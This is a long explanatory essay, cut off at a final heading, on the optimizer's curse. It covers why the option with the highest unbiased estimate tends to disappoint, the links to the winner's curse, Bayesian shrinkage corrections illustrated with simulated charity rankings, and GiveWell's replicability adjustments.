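# The optimizer's curse: why the act with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint

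## What the optimizer's curse is, shown with three options of equal value

The optimizer's curse is a result in decision analysis, the branch of management science that ranks options by putting a number on each. If somebody estimates the value of several options with some error and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than estimated. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler, of Duke University's business school, named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), though oil engineers and corporate finance researchers had described closely related effects decades earlier. It can occur whenever people choose the option with the highest estimate, such as when a firm chooses among investments, a donor among charities, or a university department among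 job candidates.

Smith and Winkler begin with a simple example in which three options are each worth exactly zero. An analyst who doesn't know this estimates the value of each option. Her errors are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. She then chooses the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the option is worth zero, so she gets 0.85 less than she expected, on average.

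The *true value* of an option is the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time, data and computing would give it. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, a firm might pay $50,000 for a consulting study when finding the true value would cost millions. The limited study produces an *estimate*, which equals the true value plus an error. An estimate is *unbiased* if its error averages zero for a given true value, as the analyst's errors do in the example. *Noise* is the random part of the error, measured by its standard deviation, which is one in the example. *Post-decision disappointment* is the amount by which the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate. The *optimizer's curse* is the average amount by which the chosen option's true value falls below its estimate because it was chosen for having the highest estimate. A *face-value maximizer* is an agent that chooses the option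 with the highest estimate without adjusting the estimates.

Some decision analysts dislike the word "true". Smith and Winkler cite Tani, who pointed out in 1978 that such a value is still subjective because it depends on what the decision maker knows. Tani preferred to speak of "authentic" probabilities, but Smith and Winkler keep "true" because it is natural and standard. A true value is already an average over everything that might happen, so a drilling project with a true value of $10 million can still end in a dry hole. Over many decisions, good luck cancels that kind of bad luck, but the average disappointment of 0.85 remains however many times the analyst repeats the exercise.

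### Why the highest of several fair estimates is too high

The highest of the three estimates is zero or below only if all three are, and the chance of that is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. So seven times in eight, the analyst picks an option whose estimate is too high. The average disappointment grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the estimates. If the standard deviation is $2 million, three equal options produce an average disappointment of $1.7 million, whatever value they share.

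The general result doesn't require the options to have equal value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof for students in a few lines. Let V be an estimate and μ a true value. Let *c* be the option with the highest estimate, which the agent chooses, and let *b* be the option that is truly best. These may be the same option.

- The estimate of *c* is at least as high as the estimate of *b*, because *c* has the highest estimate of all: V_c ≥ V_b.
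- The estimate of *b* averages out at the true value of *b*, because it is unbiased: E[V_b] = μ_b.
- The true value of *b* is at least the true value of *c*, because *b* is the best option there is: μ_b ≥ μ_c.

Taking averages over the noise and joining the three lines gives

E[V_c] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_c].

So the estimate of the chosen option is on average at least as high as its true value. (The last term is an average because the noise affects which option the agent picks.)

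The argument doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, be independent or be equally large. Strictly speaking, it needs an unbiased estimate only for the option that is truly best. The average disappointment is zero only if the highest estimate always belongs to an option that is truly best and no other option is ever estimated higher than *b*. Once the noise is large enough to put another option on top some of the time, the average disappointment is positive.

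Every estimate can be unbiased even though the one the agent acts on is too high on average. An estimate is unbiased if, when the study is repeated many times with the true value held fixed, the estimates centre on that value. But the agent knows the estimates and not the true values, so she needs the average true value of an option given the estimates she has seen, and she can't get that from unbiasedness alone. Smith and Winkler calculate it using a *prior*, a probability distribution over true values held before the estimates come in. Their correction for the curse is *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate toward the prior mean, and moves noisier estimates further.

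### More options, more disappointment, but slowly

With two equal options and noise of one, Smith and Winkler find an average disappointment of 0.56. A third option raises it to 0.85, a fourth to 1.03, and with ten it reaches 1.54. Each further option adds less than the one before. For longer lists the average disappointment is still just the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

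| Number of equal options, N | Average of the highest estimate | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The middle column has no simple exact formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it as (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ for N from two to a hundred million. The approximation is within 0.01 of all four values. Its double logarithm shows how slowly the values grow as N increases.

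The right-hand column, √(2 ln N), is a rougher guide but easier to derive. The highest of N draws will usually sit near the level that a single draw has about one chance in N of exceeding. Far out in the tail of a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding a level x falls roughly like e to the power of −x²/2. Setting that equal to 1/N and solving for x gives √(2 ln N). The true tail is somewhat thinner, so the guide runs high, though the relative gap closes as N grows. Going from a thousand options to a million adds only 1.62 to the average disappointment. Doubling √(2 ln N) requires raising the number of options to its fourth power, for example from 30 to 810,000.

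The slow growth depends on the bell curve, in which large errors quickly become rare. The expected disappointment is still large for someone who already has a long list. For a thousand draws, Max Grossmann calculates that the maximum falls between 2.68 and 4.05 standard deviations above the mean in 95 per cent of cases. An analyst choosing among three equal options escapes disappointment one time in eight, but with a thousand options she almost never does.

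### What happens when the options really differ

Smith and Winkler describe three options of identical value as in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. So they also consider options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and the same unbiased noise as before. If Δ is large, the best option nearly always gets the highest estimate, and the disappointment shrinks.

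How quickly it fades is something the original paper got wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, replaced a whole column of disappointment figures after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants drew their attention to an error, which they traced to their simulation. At Δ = 1 the paper printed 0.22, and the right figure is 0.54. The old numbers are still in circulation: Ben-Haim's lecture notes, written twelve years after the correction, reproduce them. These are some of the corrected ones:

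| Gap Δ, in units of the noise | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the row for Δ = 1, the agent picks the right option almost three times in four but is still disappointed by more than half a standard deviation on average. This is partly because a worse option needs a large lucky error to come out on top. For the option worth −1, that error must exceed the best option's by more than two units. But the best option also wins more often when its own error is positive than when it is negative, so the agent should expect less than the estimate even when she chooses correctly.

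The curse is weaker when the errors in the estimates tend to go in the same direction. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but none gains an advantage over the others. In their simplified example, two options have equal value, and each estimate is either too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the agent overestimates on average by half the fixed amount. If the errors are always the same, she overestimates as often as she underestimates, and the curse disappears. If they are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, and she overestimates by the full amount.

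Shared errors can still do harm. An agent who relies on a single wrong figure for the oil may be badly wrong about all her plans at once, though not because of how she selected among them.

### An inflated estimate and a worse choice

A face-value maximizer can go wrong in two ways. She can overestimate the value of the option she picks, and she can pick an option when a better one was available. One error occurs without the other more often than the name "curse" suggests. With three equal options, she overestimates by 0.85 but loses nothing by her choice, since the other two were also worth zero.

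At Δ = 1 she picks a lesser option 27 per cent of the time, and gives up one or two units when she does. These mistakes come from noise in the estimates. If the noise is equal and she had no reason beforehand to expect more of one option than of another, she could not have done better with the same three numbers. In that case shrinkage pulls all the estimates toward the same point by the same fraction, which leaves their order unchanged, so the top estimate is still the best bet.

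The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), makes the same point about decision trees, diagrams that alternate between choices and chance events. Suppose a planner doesn't yet know which of several situations she will face, and in each she will have two courses of action. She estimates the payoff of every action, picks the one with the higher estimate in each situation, and averages those estimates to value the whole plan. Her average will be too high. Gelman says the curse is this overestimate and doesn't imply that she is deciding badly. He had reached this result independently, with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, in the 2007 paper "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

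An inflated estimate can still do damage when it doesn't change the ranking. A firm may borrow against the projected return, set next year's budget by it, or use it to decide whether to go ahead at all. Suppose that carrying out any of the three worthless options costs 0.5. The highest of the three estimates exceeds 0.5 about two times in three, so a face-value maximizer will usually pay for something worth nothing. The inflated estimate leads to a bad choice here because doing nothing is a fourth option, and its value is known without noise.

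When some estimates are noisier than others, the option with the highest estimate may not be the best bet. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), which introduced the result to readers of the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to about 20 coins in either direction, and they range from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the labels at face value picks the box marked 60, but each of the nine holds 45 coins, so she gets five fewer than the first box holds. Another commenter thinks that correcting for the noise will usually lower an agent's expectations without changing her pick. That seems right when the estimates are about equally reliable, but it is a much less safe assumption when some options have been studied for years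 and others are guesses.

### Oil leases, capital projects and the neighbours of the curse

The oil industry was the first to encounter the problem, in auctions. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned so little. They wrote that, excluding the years before 1950, the Gulf had "paid off at something less than the local credit union". They proposed that the company that wins a tract tends to be the one that has overestimated the oil in it. A firm's estimates could be correct on average across all the tracts it bid on and still be too high for the tracts it won. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported this with a formal model and established it under more general conditions.

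Economists know this as the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes two versions. In the first, the winner pays more than the prize is worth. In the second, the prize is worth less than the winner's expert estimated, though the winner may still profit. Thaler also reports an experiment in which selection led winners to overpay on average, even though the average estimate was too low. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars, each holding $8 worth of coins or other small objects, to business students in Boston. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

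The field evidence is more mixed. Thaler cites a study of 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969, in which 62 per cent of the leases were dry and firms lost an average of $192,128 per lease in present value. A later analysis of the same sales, using a different discount rate and price assumptions, found that the firms had made a profit. But it also found that 12 of 18 major bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. This is decent evidence that the firms overbid, but weaker evidence of why they did.

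Two further papers applied the idea outside auctions. Brown, in 1974, considered a firm that reviews many capital projects and funds a few. The funded projects will tend to bring in less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased for the full set. Harrison and March, in 1984, studied post-decision surprise, their term for the difference between what a decision maker expected and what she got. They concluded that disappointment will follow any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler gives the example of a department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better its hire will be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations. Smith and Winkler generalized these results for decision analysis and suggested that the curse may help explain why executives are often sceptical of the analyses they commission.

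The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse have a similar mathematical structure, but in an auction many bidders estimate one prize, whereas in the optimizer's curse one agent estimates many options. A bidder has to consider her rivals, because the more of them she beats, the more likely it is that she overestimated the prize. The lone agent has no rivals, and no one else's bid affects what she pays. The winner's curse is also partly a claim about behaviour, since it depends on bidders failing to allow for it, and Thaler notes that it cannot occur if all of them are rational. Smith and Winkler's result is a theorem about a procedure, and it holds for anyone who follows that procedure, however intelligent.

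Regression to the mean is broader than the optimizer's curse. An extreme measurement, high or low, tends to be followed by a less extreme one, whether or not anyone made a decision in between. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) draws the connection with the *Sports Illustrated* cover jinx, the belief that athletes do worse after appearing on the magazine's cover. Athletes reach the cover through an exceptional run, which is partly luck. The optimizer's curse is the effect of this tendency on someone who takes the highest measurement at face value and acts on it. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once somebody optimizes it, is more loosely related.

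Analysts' optimism can also cause disappointment, and it is probably the first thing a disappointed executive suspects. Optimism biases the estimates before anyone chooses an option, so in principle a firm can tell it from the curse by looking at the options it turned down. With three equal options and unbiased estimates, the chosen option falls 0.85 short of its estimate on average, and the two rejected ones would have beaten theirs by about 0.42 each. If the analysts were uniformly and heavily optimistic, the rejected options would have disappointed too. But firms seldom carry out the projects they reject, so the results that could clear the analysts usually don't exist.

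## How shrinking estimates corrects a ranking of thirty imaginary charities

In a computer simulation, the true value of every option is known, whereas a firm seldom learns what its rejected projects would have earned. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, simulates an evaluator who ranks 30 charities by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The program draws the true values from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives, so about half the charities do net harm. It then adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 50 lives to each true value, and the evaluator sees only the sum.

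She funds the charity with the highest estimate. Over ten thousand runs, that estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or about 25 per cent more than the charity really saved. She still picked the best charity in slightly more than half of the runs, and when she missed it, she usually picked the second or third best.

### From an estimate to an expected true value

Suppose one of these charities is estimated to save 250 lives. It might really save 200, with an error of +50, or 300, with an error of −50. Those two errors are equally likely, but a true value near 200 is about twelve times as common in this model as one near 300. So the evaluator should expect it to save fewer than 250. Bayes' rule gives the exact number. It multiplies the prior probability of each true value by the probability of getting this estimate if that were the true value.

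Let V be the estimate, μ the true value, m the prior mean, τ the standard deviation of the true values and σ the noise. Given V, the probability density of μ is proportional to

exp(−(V − μ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(μ − m)² / 2τ²).

As a function of μ this is another bell curve, and a bell curve has its mean at its peak. The derivative of the logarithm is zero there, so

(V − μ)/σ² = (μ − m)/τ².

Solving for μ gives the *posterior mean*, the average true value of an option in the light of its estimate:

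posterior mean = αV + (1 − α)m, where α = 1/(1 + σ²/τ²).

Smith and Winkler proposed this correction in *The optimizer's curse*. The factor α is the weight given to the estimate, and the prior mean gets the rest. For the charities above, σ²/τ² is 2,500/10,000, or 0.25, which makes α equal to 0.8. The prior mean is zero, so an estimate of 250 becomes 200. If the noise were 200 instead of 50, α would be 0.2 and the same estimate would become 50. The true value of a charity corrected to 200 is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 45 around that figure.

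α depends on how noisy the estimates are relative to the spread of the true values. If one group of charities has estimates twice as noisy as another's and true values twice as spread out, both groups should have the same α. Titotal's rule of thumb, that making an estimate ten times noisier cuts α by a factor of about a hundred, works only if the noise is already much larger than the real differences. Raising the noise from 50 to 500, for example, cuts α from 0.8 to 0.04, a factor of about twenty.

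People can also misapply α by switching units. In an example from the LessWrong post *How much do you believe your results*, noise and true quality have the same variance, so expected quality is half of measured performance. The halving holds in lives or dollars but not in standard deviations, because measured performance includes the noise and so varies more than quality does. The post corrects an earlier one, which had concluded that a score four standard deviations above average implies a true value two standard deviations above average. The right answer is about 2.8.

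### More charities raise the gain and the disappointment together

The overestimate of 25 per cent doesn't depend on there being 30 charities. When all the estimates are equally noisy and the prior mean is zero, the true value of the chosen charity is on average αV, and the overestimate is the remaining (1 − α)V. Dividing the second by the first gives

overestimate / true gain = (1 − α)/α = σ²/τ².

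This ratio doesn't depend on the number of charities. It is 0.25 with noise of 50 and 4 with noise of 200. If the prior mean isn't zero, the true gain is the chosen charity's true value minus the prior mean.

To get the amounts themselves, one multiplies the expected maximum of N standard normal draws by the standard deviation of the estimates, √(σ² + τ²). That gives these averages, in lives per million dollars:

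| Number of charities | Noise | Highest estimate | True value of that charity | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 95 | 76 | 19 |
| 30 | 50 | 228 | 183 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 362 | 290 | 72 |
| 3 | 200 | 189 | 38 | 151 |
| 30 | 200 | 457 | 91 | 365 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 725 | 145 | 580 |

An evaluator who looks at a thousand charities instead of thirty will be more disappointed, but she will also save over 100 more lives per million dollars if the noise is 50. Shortening the list to avoid the curse would therefore be a mistake. In the example with three worthless options, adding more only increased the disappointment, because all the options had the same true value.

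Raising the noise from 50 to 200 doubles the highest estimate but leads to choosing a charity with half the true value.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

Titotal next splits the list into 15 "grounded" charities with noise of 50 and 15 "speculative" ones with noise of 200. The true values of both groups come from the same distribution, so neither group is better on average. The speculative charity with the highest estimate has an average estimate of about 388 lives but an average true value of about 78. For the grounded charity with the highest estimate, the averages are about 194 and 155.

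An evaluator who takes the estimates at face value and funds the charity with the highest one therefore picks a speculative charity most of the time. In titotal's simulations, she did so in 93 per cent of runs, and in about 70 per cent of runs the charity at the top of the grounded group was better than the one she picked. An evaluator who ignored the speculative charities and funded the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives.

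As with the boxes of gold coins, the original ranking is wrong, and shrinking the estimates changes it. The correction multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded charity's to tie with it. A speculative estimate of 500 shrinks to 100 and ranks below a grounded estimate of 130, which shrinks to 104.

With the corrected estimates, the evaluator chose a grounded charity in 90 per cent of runs and the better of the two group leaders in 75 per cent. She also saved more lives on average than if she had funded only grounded charities, because she still used whatever information the speculative charities' estimates contained and chose one of those charities when its estimate was high enough.

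This doesn't show that speculative causes are worse in general. As titotal points out, you can be extremely certain that buying yourself an Xbox saves no lives, but that certainty doesn't make it a better use of money than malaria vaccines. The result also assumes that both groups have the same spread of true values. If the speculative charities' true values had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, α would be 0.8 for both groups, and the evaluator would be right to fund a speculative charity almost every time. Defenders of speculative causes often believe something like this, that the best of them are enormously better than anything with good evidence behind it. The formula can't settle whether they are right, because it takes the spread of true values as an input.

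### Shared errors, heavy tails, pessimism and portfolios

The model assumes that the errors are independent and that everything follows a bell curve. Shared errors weaken the curse, as they did for the plans for one oil field. Suppose all 30 charities are speculative, and half the variance of their errors comes from a figure that every estimate uses, such as a child mortality rate. The average overestimate falls from 365 to 236, and the true value of the chosen charity rises from 91 to 118. If she treated the errors as independent and kept α at 0.2, she would expect only about 71 lives from a charity that saves 118. Titotal warns that ignoring correlation leads to overcorrection.

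The shapes of the distributions of true values and errors matter most at the top of the list. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve does. If the true values have heavy tails and the errors don't, a few charities are so much better than the rest that ordinary errors are too small to obscure them, and the curse weakens. If instead the errors have the heavy tails, the curse gets worse.

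A more general version of the correction helps to explain this. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, a set of lecture notes, presents a result known as Tweedie's formula, which requires normal errors but lets the true values follow any distribution:

posterior mean = V + σ² × (slope of the log density of estimates at V).

High estimates are rarer than middling ones, so the slope at the top of the list is normally negative and the correction lowers the estimate. If the true values have heavy tails, estimates become rarer only slowly toward the top, so the slope is shallow and a very high estimate needs little correction. For normal true values with a mean of zero, the slope is −V/(σ² + τ²), and the formula reduces to αV.

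Subtracting the same amount from every estimate can remove the average overestimate of the top choice, but it doesn't change the ranking. With 30 speculative charities, an evaluator would have to subtract 365 lives from each estimate. Her figure for the top choice would then be right on average, but she would underestimate any given charity about 97 per cent of the time. The amount would also have to change with the length of the list, from 151 lives for three charities to 580 for a thousand, whereas α stays at 0.2. Because the ranking would be the same, the speculative charity would still beat the grounded one in 93 per cent of cases.

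Splitting the money among several top charities doesn't remove the curse either, because the second and third estimates are also too high. If she divides her budget equally among the top three of 30 speculative charities, the average overestimate drops from 365 to about 300, but the lives saved also drop, from 91 to 75, so giving everything to the top charity is still the best choice.

Splitting the money among several charities does better than funding only the top one when the evaluator is wrong about the noise. Suppose 29 charities have noise of 50 and one has noise of 500, but she doesn't know the noisy one exists. It will rank first about a third of the time, and when it does, it will save only about 20 lives per million dollars on average. If she funds the top two equally, she saves roughly 140 lives per million dollars, compared with 130 if she funds only the top one. If she knew which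 charity was noisy and shrank its estimate, she would save about 180.

### Why selection needs no second correction

The formula for α does not depend on how many charities the evaluator looked at or whether the charity in question ranked first. That seems suspicious, since the curse is an effect of selection. The statistician A. P. Dawid examined this puzzle in "Selection paradoxes of Bayesian inference" (1994). García Rasines quotes him as concluding that for a Bayesian "no further adjustment for selection is required".

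Choosing the charity with the highest shrunk estimate does not lead to disappointment on average, because the choice depends only on the estimates, which the evaluator has already taken into account. Suppose she hears that a charity with an estimate of 250 came first out of 30. She learns only that the other 29 estimates were lower. If she knows the prior, and the true values and errors are independent, she can use those 29 estimates to learn about the other charities but not about this one. More generally, for any set of estimates, the expected true value of each charity equals its posterior mean, including the one she chooses. The expected gap between the chosen charity's posterior mean and its true value is therefore zero for every set of estimates, and so zero on average over all of them.

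In titotal's simulations, the corrected figure for the top charity was too low as often as it was too high. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, demonstrates this more directly. He simulated groups of ten true values with a variance of one and added errors with a variance of four, the same ratio as for the speculative charities. He took a random member from each of 500 groups, and the member with the highest observed value from each of another 500. He then fitted a line to each set to predict the true value from the observed one. In theory the slope should be 0.2 in both cases. He got 0.19 for the random members and 0.20 for the selected ones.

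The corrected estimates are biased in the usual statistical sense. If a grounded charity really saves 200 lives, its estimates will average 200 and its corrected estimates will average 160, so the correction tends to underrate good charities. But the evaluator has to rely on estimates because she doesn't know the true values, and the charities with a corrected estimate of 160 have true values that average 160.

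A Bayesian does sometimes have to adjust for selection, as the statistician Yekutieli argued in 2012. In the ranking, each estimate has its own true value, so choosing a high estimate also tends to choose a high true value. But suppose a single charity repeats a trial until it gets a good result, then publishes only that result without saying how many trials it ran. The charity's true value is the same in every trial, and a good result was bound to turn up eventually. García Rasines shows that the evaluator should then divide the probability of each true value by the chance that a trial would come out well given that value. This gives more weight to low true values, which make a good result less likely, and so lowers her estimate further.

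### What happens if the prior is wrong

Dawid's argument holds only if the evaluator's prior is right. In the simulation, she can know the spread of true values because a programmer chose it. Real evaluators see only estimates, whose variance is the sum of the variance of the true values and the variance of the errors. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 112, the true values could have a standard deviation of 100 and the errors 50, or the reverse. An estimate of 250 should become 200 in the first case and 50 in the second. The estimates look the same in both cases, so evaluators need outside evidence about the size of the errors.

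An evaluator who feels she knows very little may choose a very wide prior to be cautious. Statisticians often do this so that the data largely determine the result, when the option wasn't selected for its high estimate. In a ranking, however, a very wide prior brings back the optimizer's curse. If she sets the spread of true values at 1,000 lives instead of 100, α for the speculative charities rises from 0.2 to 0.96. The average top estimate of 457 then shrinks only to 439, when it should shrink to 91. Her prior amounts to a belief that charities saving a thousand lives per million dollars are common. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, makes the same criticism of such priors in drug research, calling them "infinitely informative about themselves" and saying that checking one might take dozens, hundreds or even thousands of true drug effects.

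Even with the right prior mean and spread, an evaluator can go wrong if she treats related options as unrelated. Suppose the charities all run versions of the same bed net programme, and she is unsure how good such programmes are in general. The other charities' estimates are then evidence about the top charity. Senn works through a case in which the top estimate is 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is half the prior variance. The simple formula shrinks the 3 to 2. If the evaluator believes all versions of the programme are equally good and has estimates for a hundred of them, the answer is close to 1. If she thinks half the prior variance lies between programmes and half between versions of the same programme, the answer happens to be 2 again. If she thinks more of the variance lies between versions, the answer is somewhat higher than 2.

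The correction to the 3 now depends on how it compares with the average of the other estimates, so the evaluator can no longer correct one charity at a time. Dawid's point still holds, because the calculations don't use the fact that the 3 was the highest estimate. Statisticians call a prior with more than one level, like this one, hierarchical. Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* that Smith and Winkler's paper and his own both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

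Titotal argues that the correction is most needed when the evidence is weak, but weak evidence also makes the noise and the prior hard to estimate, so a clumsy correction could do more harm than good. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, for much the same reasons. The worry is fair, but taking estimates at face value also assumes a value for α. It sets α to 1, which is right only if there is no noise or if the true values have an unlimited spread. For speculative charities, a rough guess at α is likely to be more accurate than 1.

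### When the highest estimate is a warning sign

The formula also requires the evaluator to know how noisy each estimate is. Suppose she has the same mixture of grounded and speculative charities, half of each, but somebody has lost the labels. She then has to use the estimate itself to judge which kind of charity she is looking at. Extreme estimates mostly come from speculative charities, so a very high estimate is evidence that the charity's estimate isn't worth much:

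| Estimate | Chance that the charity is grounded | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 56 |
| 225 | 30% | 86 |
| 340 | 6% | 80 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 100 |

A charity with an estimate of 225 has a higher expected true value than one with an estimate of 340. Above 340, the expected true value rises again, because the charity is almost certainly speculative and each further life in the estimate adds a fifth of a life to the expected true value. If noise levels had no upper limit, it might never rise again, since a higher estimate could always point to a noisier charity. Shrinkage with a single α can't produce this pattern, because it never ranks a lower estimate above a higher one.

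Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, show that the same thing can happen with human performance, and the people with the best results may not have the highest expected ability. Liu and Tsay (2023) explain the model behind this in *A normative theory of luck*. In this model, people differ fairly little in merit but a great deal in how strongly early luck builds on itself, for instance through word of mouth. The very top performers tend to be those whose early luck grew the most, and people slightly below them have the highest expected merit.

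Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that had reached the top 20 did no better than positions 40 to 45 with their next single, on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next position. This fits the model, though a flop may follow a hit for other reasons, such as changing fashion. In their own survey about academic papers, Liu and Tsay found the dip in the middle of the range. Among fairly highly cited papers, especially in management, those with more citations could get fewer votes for impact. That is closer to the pattern in the table, where the expected true value falls and then recovers.

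The dip can occur even if no options are labelled as noisier in advance. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates 50 firms, each with high or low skill and a level of luck that stays fixed for the firm's lifetime. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing tenth. If luck follows a bell curve, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If it follows a heavy-tailed t-distribution, the share rises at first and then falls back toward the 50 per cent it started from. A t-distribution results when each firm's luck follows a bell curve whose width varies randomly from firm to firm, so this is the problem of the lost labels with infinitely many kinds of label. The paper also proves that extremely high performance stops being informative about skill exactly when the noise is long-tailed, a term for a large class of heavy-tailed distributions.

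They also find that selection works under both distributions if luck changes from period to period, because a firm then faces a new test each time and can't survive on one stroke of enormous luck. This gives the evaluator a reason to pay for a second study of the leading charities, with new data and independent errors, before she trusts the top estimate on her list.

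## The correction applied to GiveWell's charities and to online experiments

Outside a simulation, an evaluator has to estimate the noise and the spread of true values. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends a few to donors, relies mostly on judgment for both. A company that runs hundreds of randomized tests on its website can calculate them from its own records.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

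In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky objected to a common way of choosing charities. A donor estimates the good a dollar would do at each charity, often by multiplying several guesses, and gives to the one with the highest estimate. She admits that the estimate is rough, but treats it as the expected value because she thinks it is as likely to be too low as too high.

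Karnofsky thinks this method treats wild guesses the same as careful measurements. Suppose somebody can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. By the donor's method, she should let the child drown. The method also gives charities a reason to hide the details of their work, since the details might show that they achieve less than the theoretical estimate.

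He illustrates the remedy with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by users' reviews. It scored each beer as

v/(v + m) × R + m/(v + m) × C,

where v is the number of reviews, R is their average, C is the average for all beers (3.66 at the time) and m was set at 10. In effect, every beer started with ten average reviews. Three five-star reviews gave a beer a score of only 3.97, while a hundred gave it 4.88.

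The site's score is the shrinkage formula with α equal to v/(v + m), so m is the variance among reviews of a single beer divided by the variance in true quality between beers. A site with millions of reviews could estimate both variances and use them to choose m. Karnofsky noted that the site gave no formal reason for choosing 10 over 1 or 100, and he couldn't see what such a reason would look like. GiveWell's prior is harder to estimate. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average deworming charity, the average health charity, the average charity or the average altruistic expenditure, and nobody knows any of those averages.

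Karnofsky also applies the formula to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens enormous harm unless you hand over a few dollars. If the threatened harm is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify paying. He gives the value of actions a bell-curve prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and supposes that a claim of size X has noise with a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is then X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and a claim of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001. This result depends on the noise growing in proportion to the claim and on the prior having thin tails.

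Karnofsky concluded that evaluators need to make this kind of adjustment but can rarely do it reasonably with an explicit calculation, and that GiveWell should therefore prefer strong evidence and use a good deal of intuition.

### How GiveWell adjusts the evidence on deworming

Deworming programmes give children tablets against parasitic worms, and the main evidence that this raises their income as adults is a single trial in Busia, Kenya. Researchers surveyed the participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (Cohen 2023) gives the pooled effect as 0.109 in the logarithm of income, or roughly 11 per cent. GiveWell's prior was an effect of about 1 per cent, based on what other studies had found about the ways deworming might raise income. Its best guess after taking the trial into account is about 1.4 per cent, so it multiplies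 the measured effect by 0.13, which it calls a replicability adjustment.

GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, confirms the figure and gives two reasons for it. No one has replicated the result elsewhere, and it seems implausibly large given the small effects on things like years of schooling. GiveWell multiplies the trial results for vitamin A supplements by 0.74 and makes little or no adjustment to those for seasonal malaria medicine.

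The α of the shrinkage formula is only about 0.04 here, not 0.13. This is the weight the trial must get for its finding of 10.9 per cent to move a prior of 1 per cent to a best guess of 1.4 per cent. That weight would be right if the standard deviation of the trial's noise were nearly five times that of the prior.

The multiplier should depend on what a trial finds, because applying 0.13 to every result would still favour the most implausible ones. Cohen also adjusts the three surveys separately, in case the effect changes over time. The measured effects of 0.234, 0.185 and 0.066 get multipliers of 0.07, 0.08 and 0.19, which leave about 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3 per cent. The formula makes larger cuts to more surprising results.

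A GiveWell staff paper from 2018, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, shows one way to calculate such a number. If deworming raises income by improving children's cognition, short-term studies of cognition suggest an effect on income between −3.5 and 3.7 per cent, with 90 per cent probability. The estimate from Kenya at that time was 14.3 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 4.5 to 23. Combining the two gives about 2 per cent, or 14 per cent of the measured effect. The same calculation gives 16 per cent of the measured effect if the benefit comes through extra schooling, and 4 per cent if it comes through weight gain.

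The paper uses 16 per cent, the highest of the three estimates, because only one pathway has to work. Choosing the highest estimate risks the optimizer's curse, but the pathways' effects might also add up, so 16 per cent isn't clearly too high. The paper openly acknowledges other weaknesses, including that it makes no allowance for the quality of the studies.

### Would a further correction count the same error twice?

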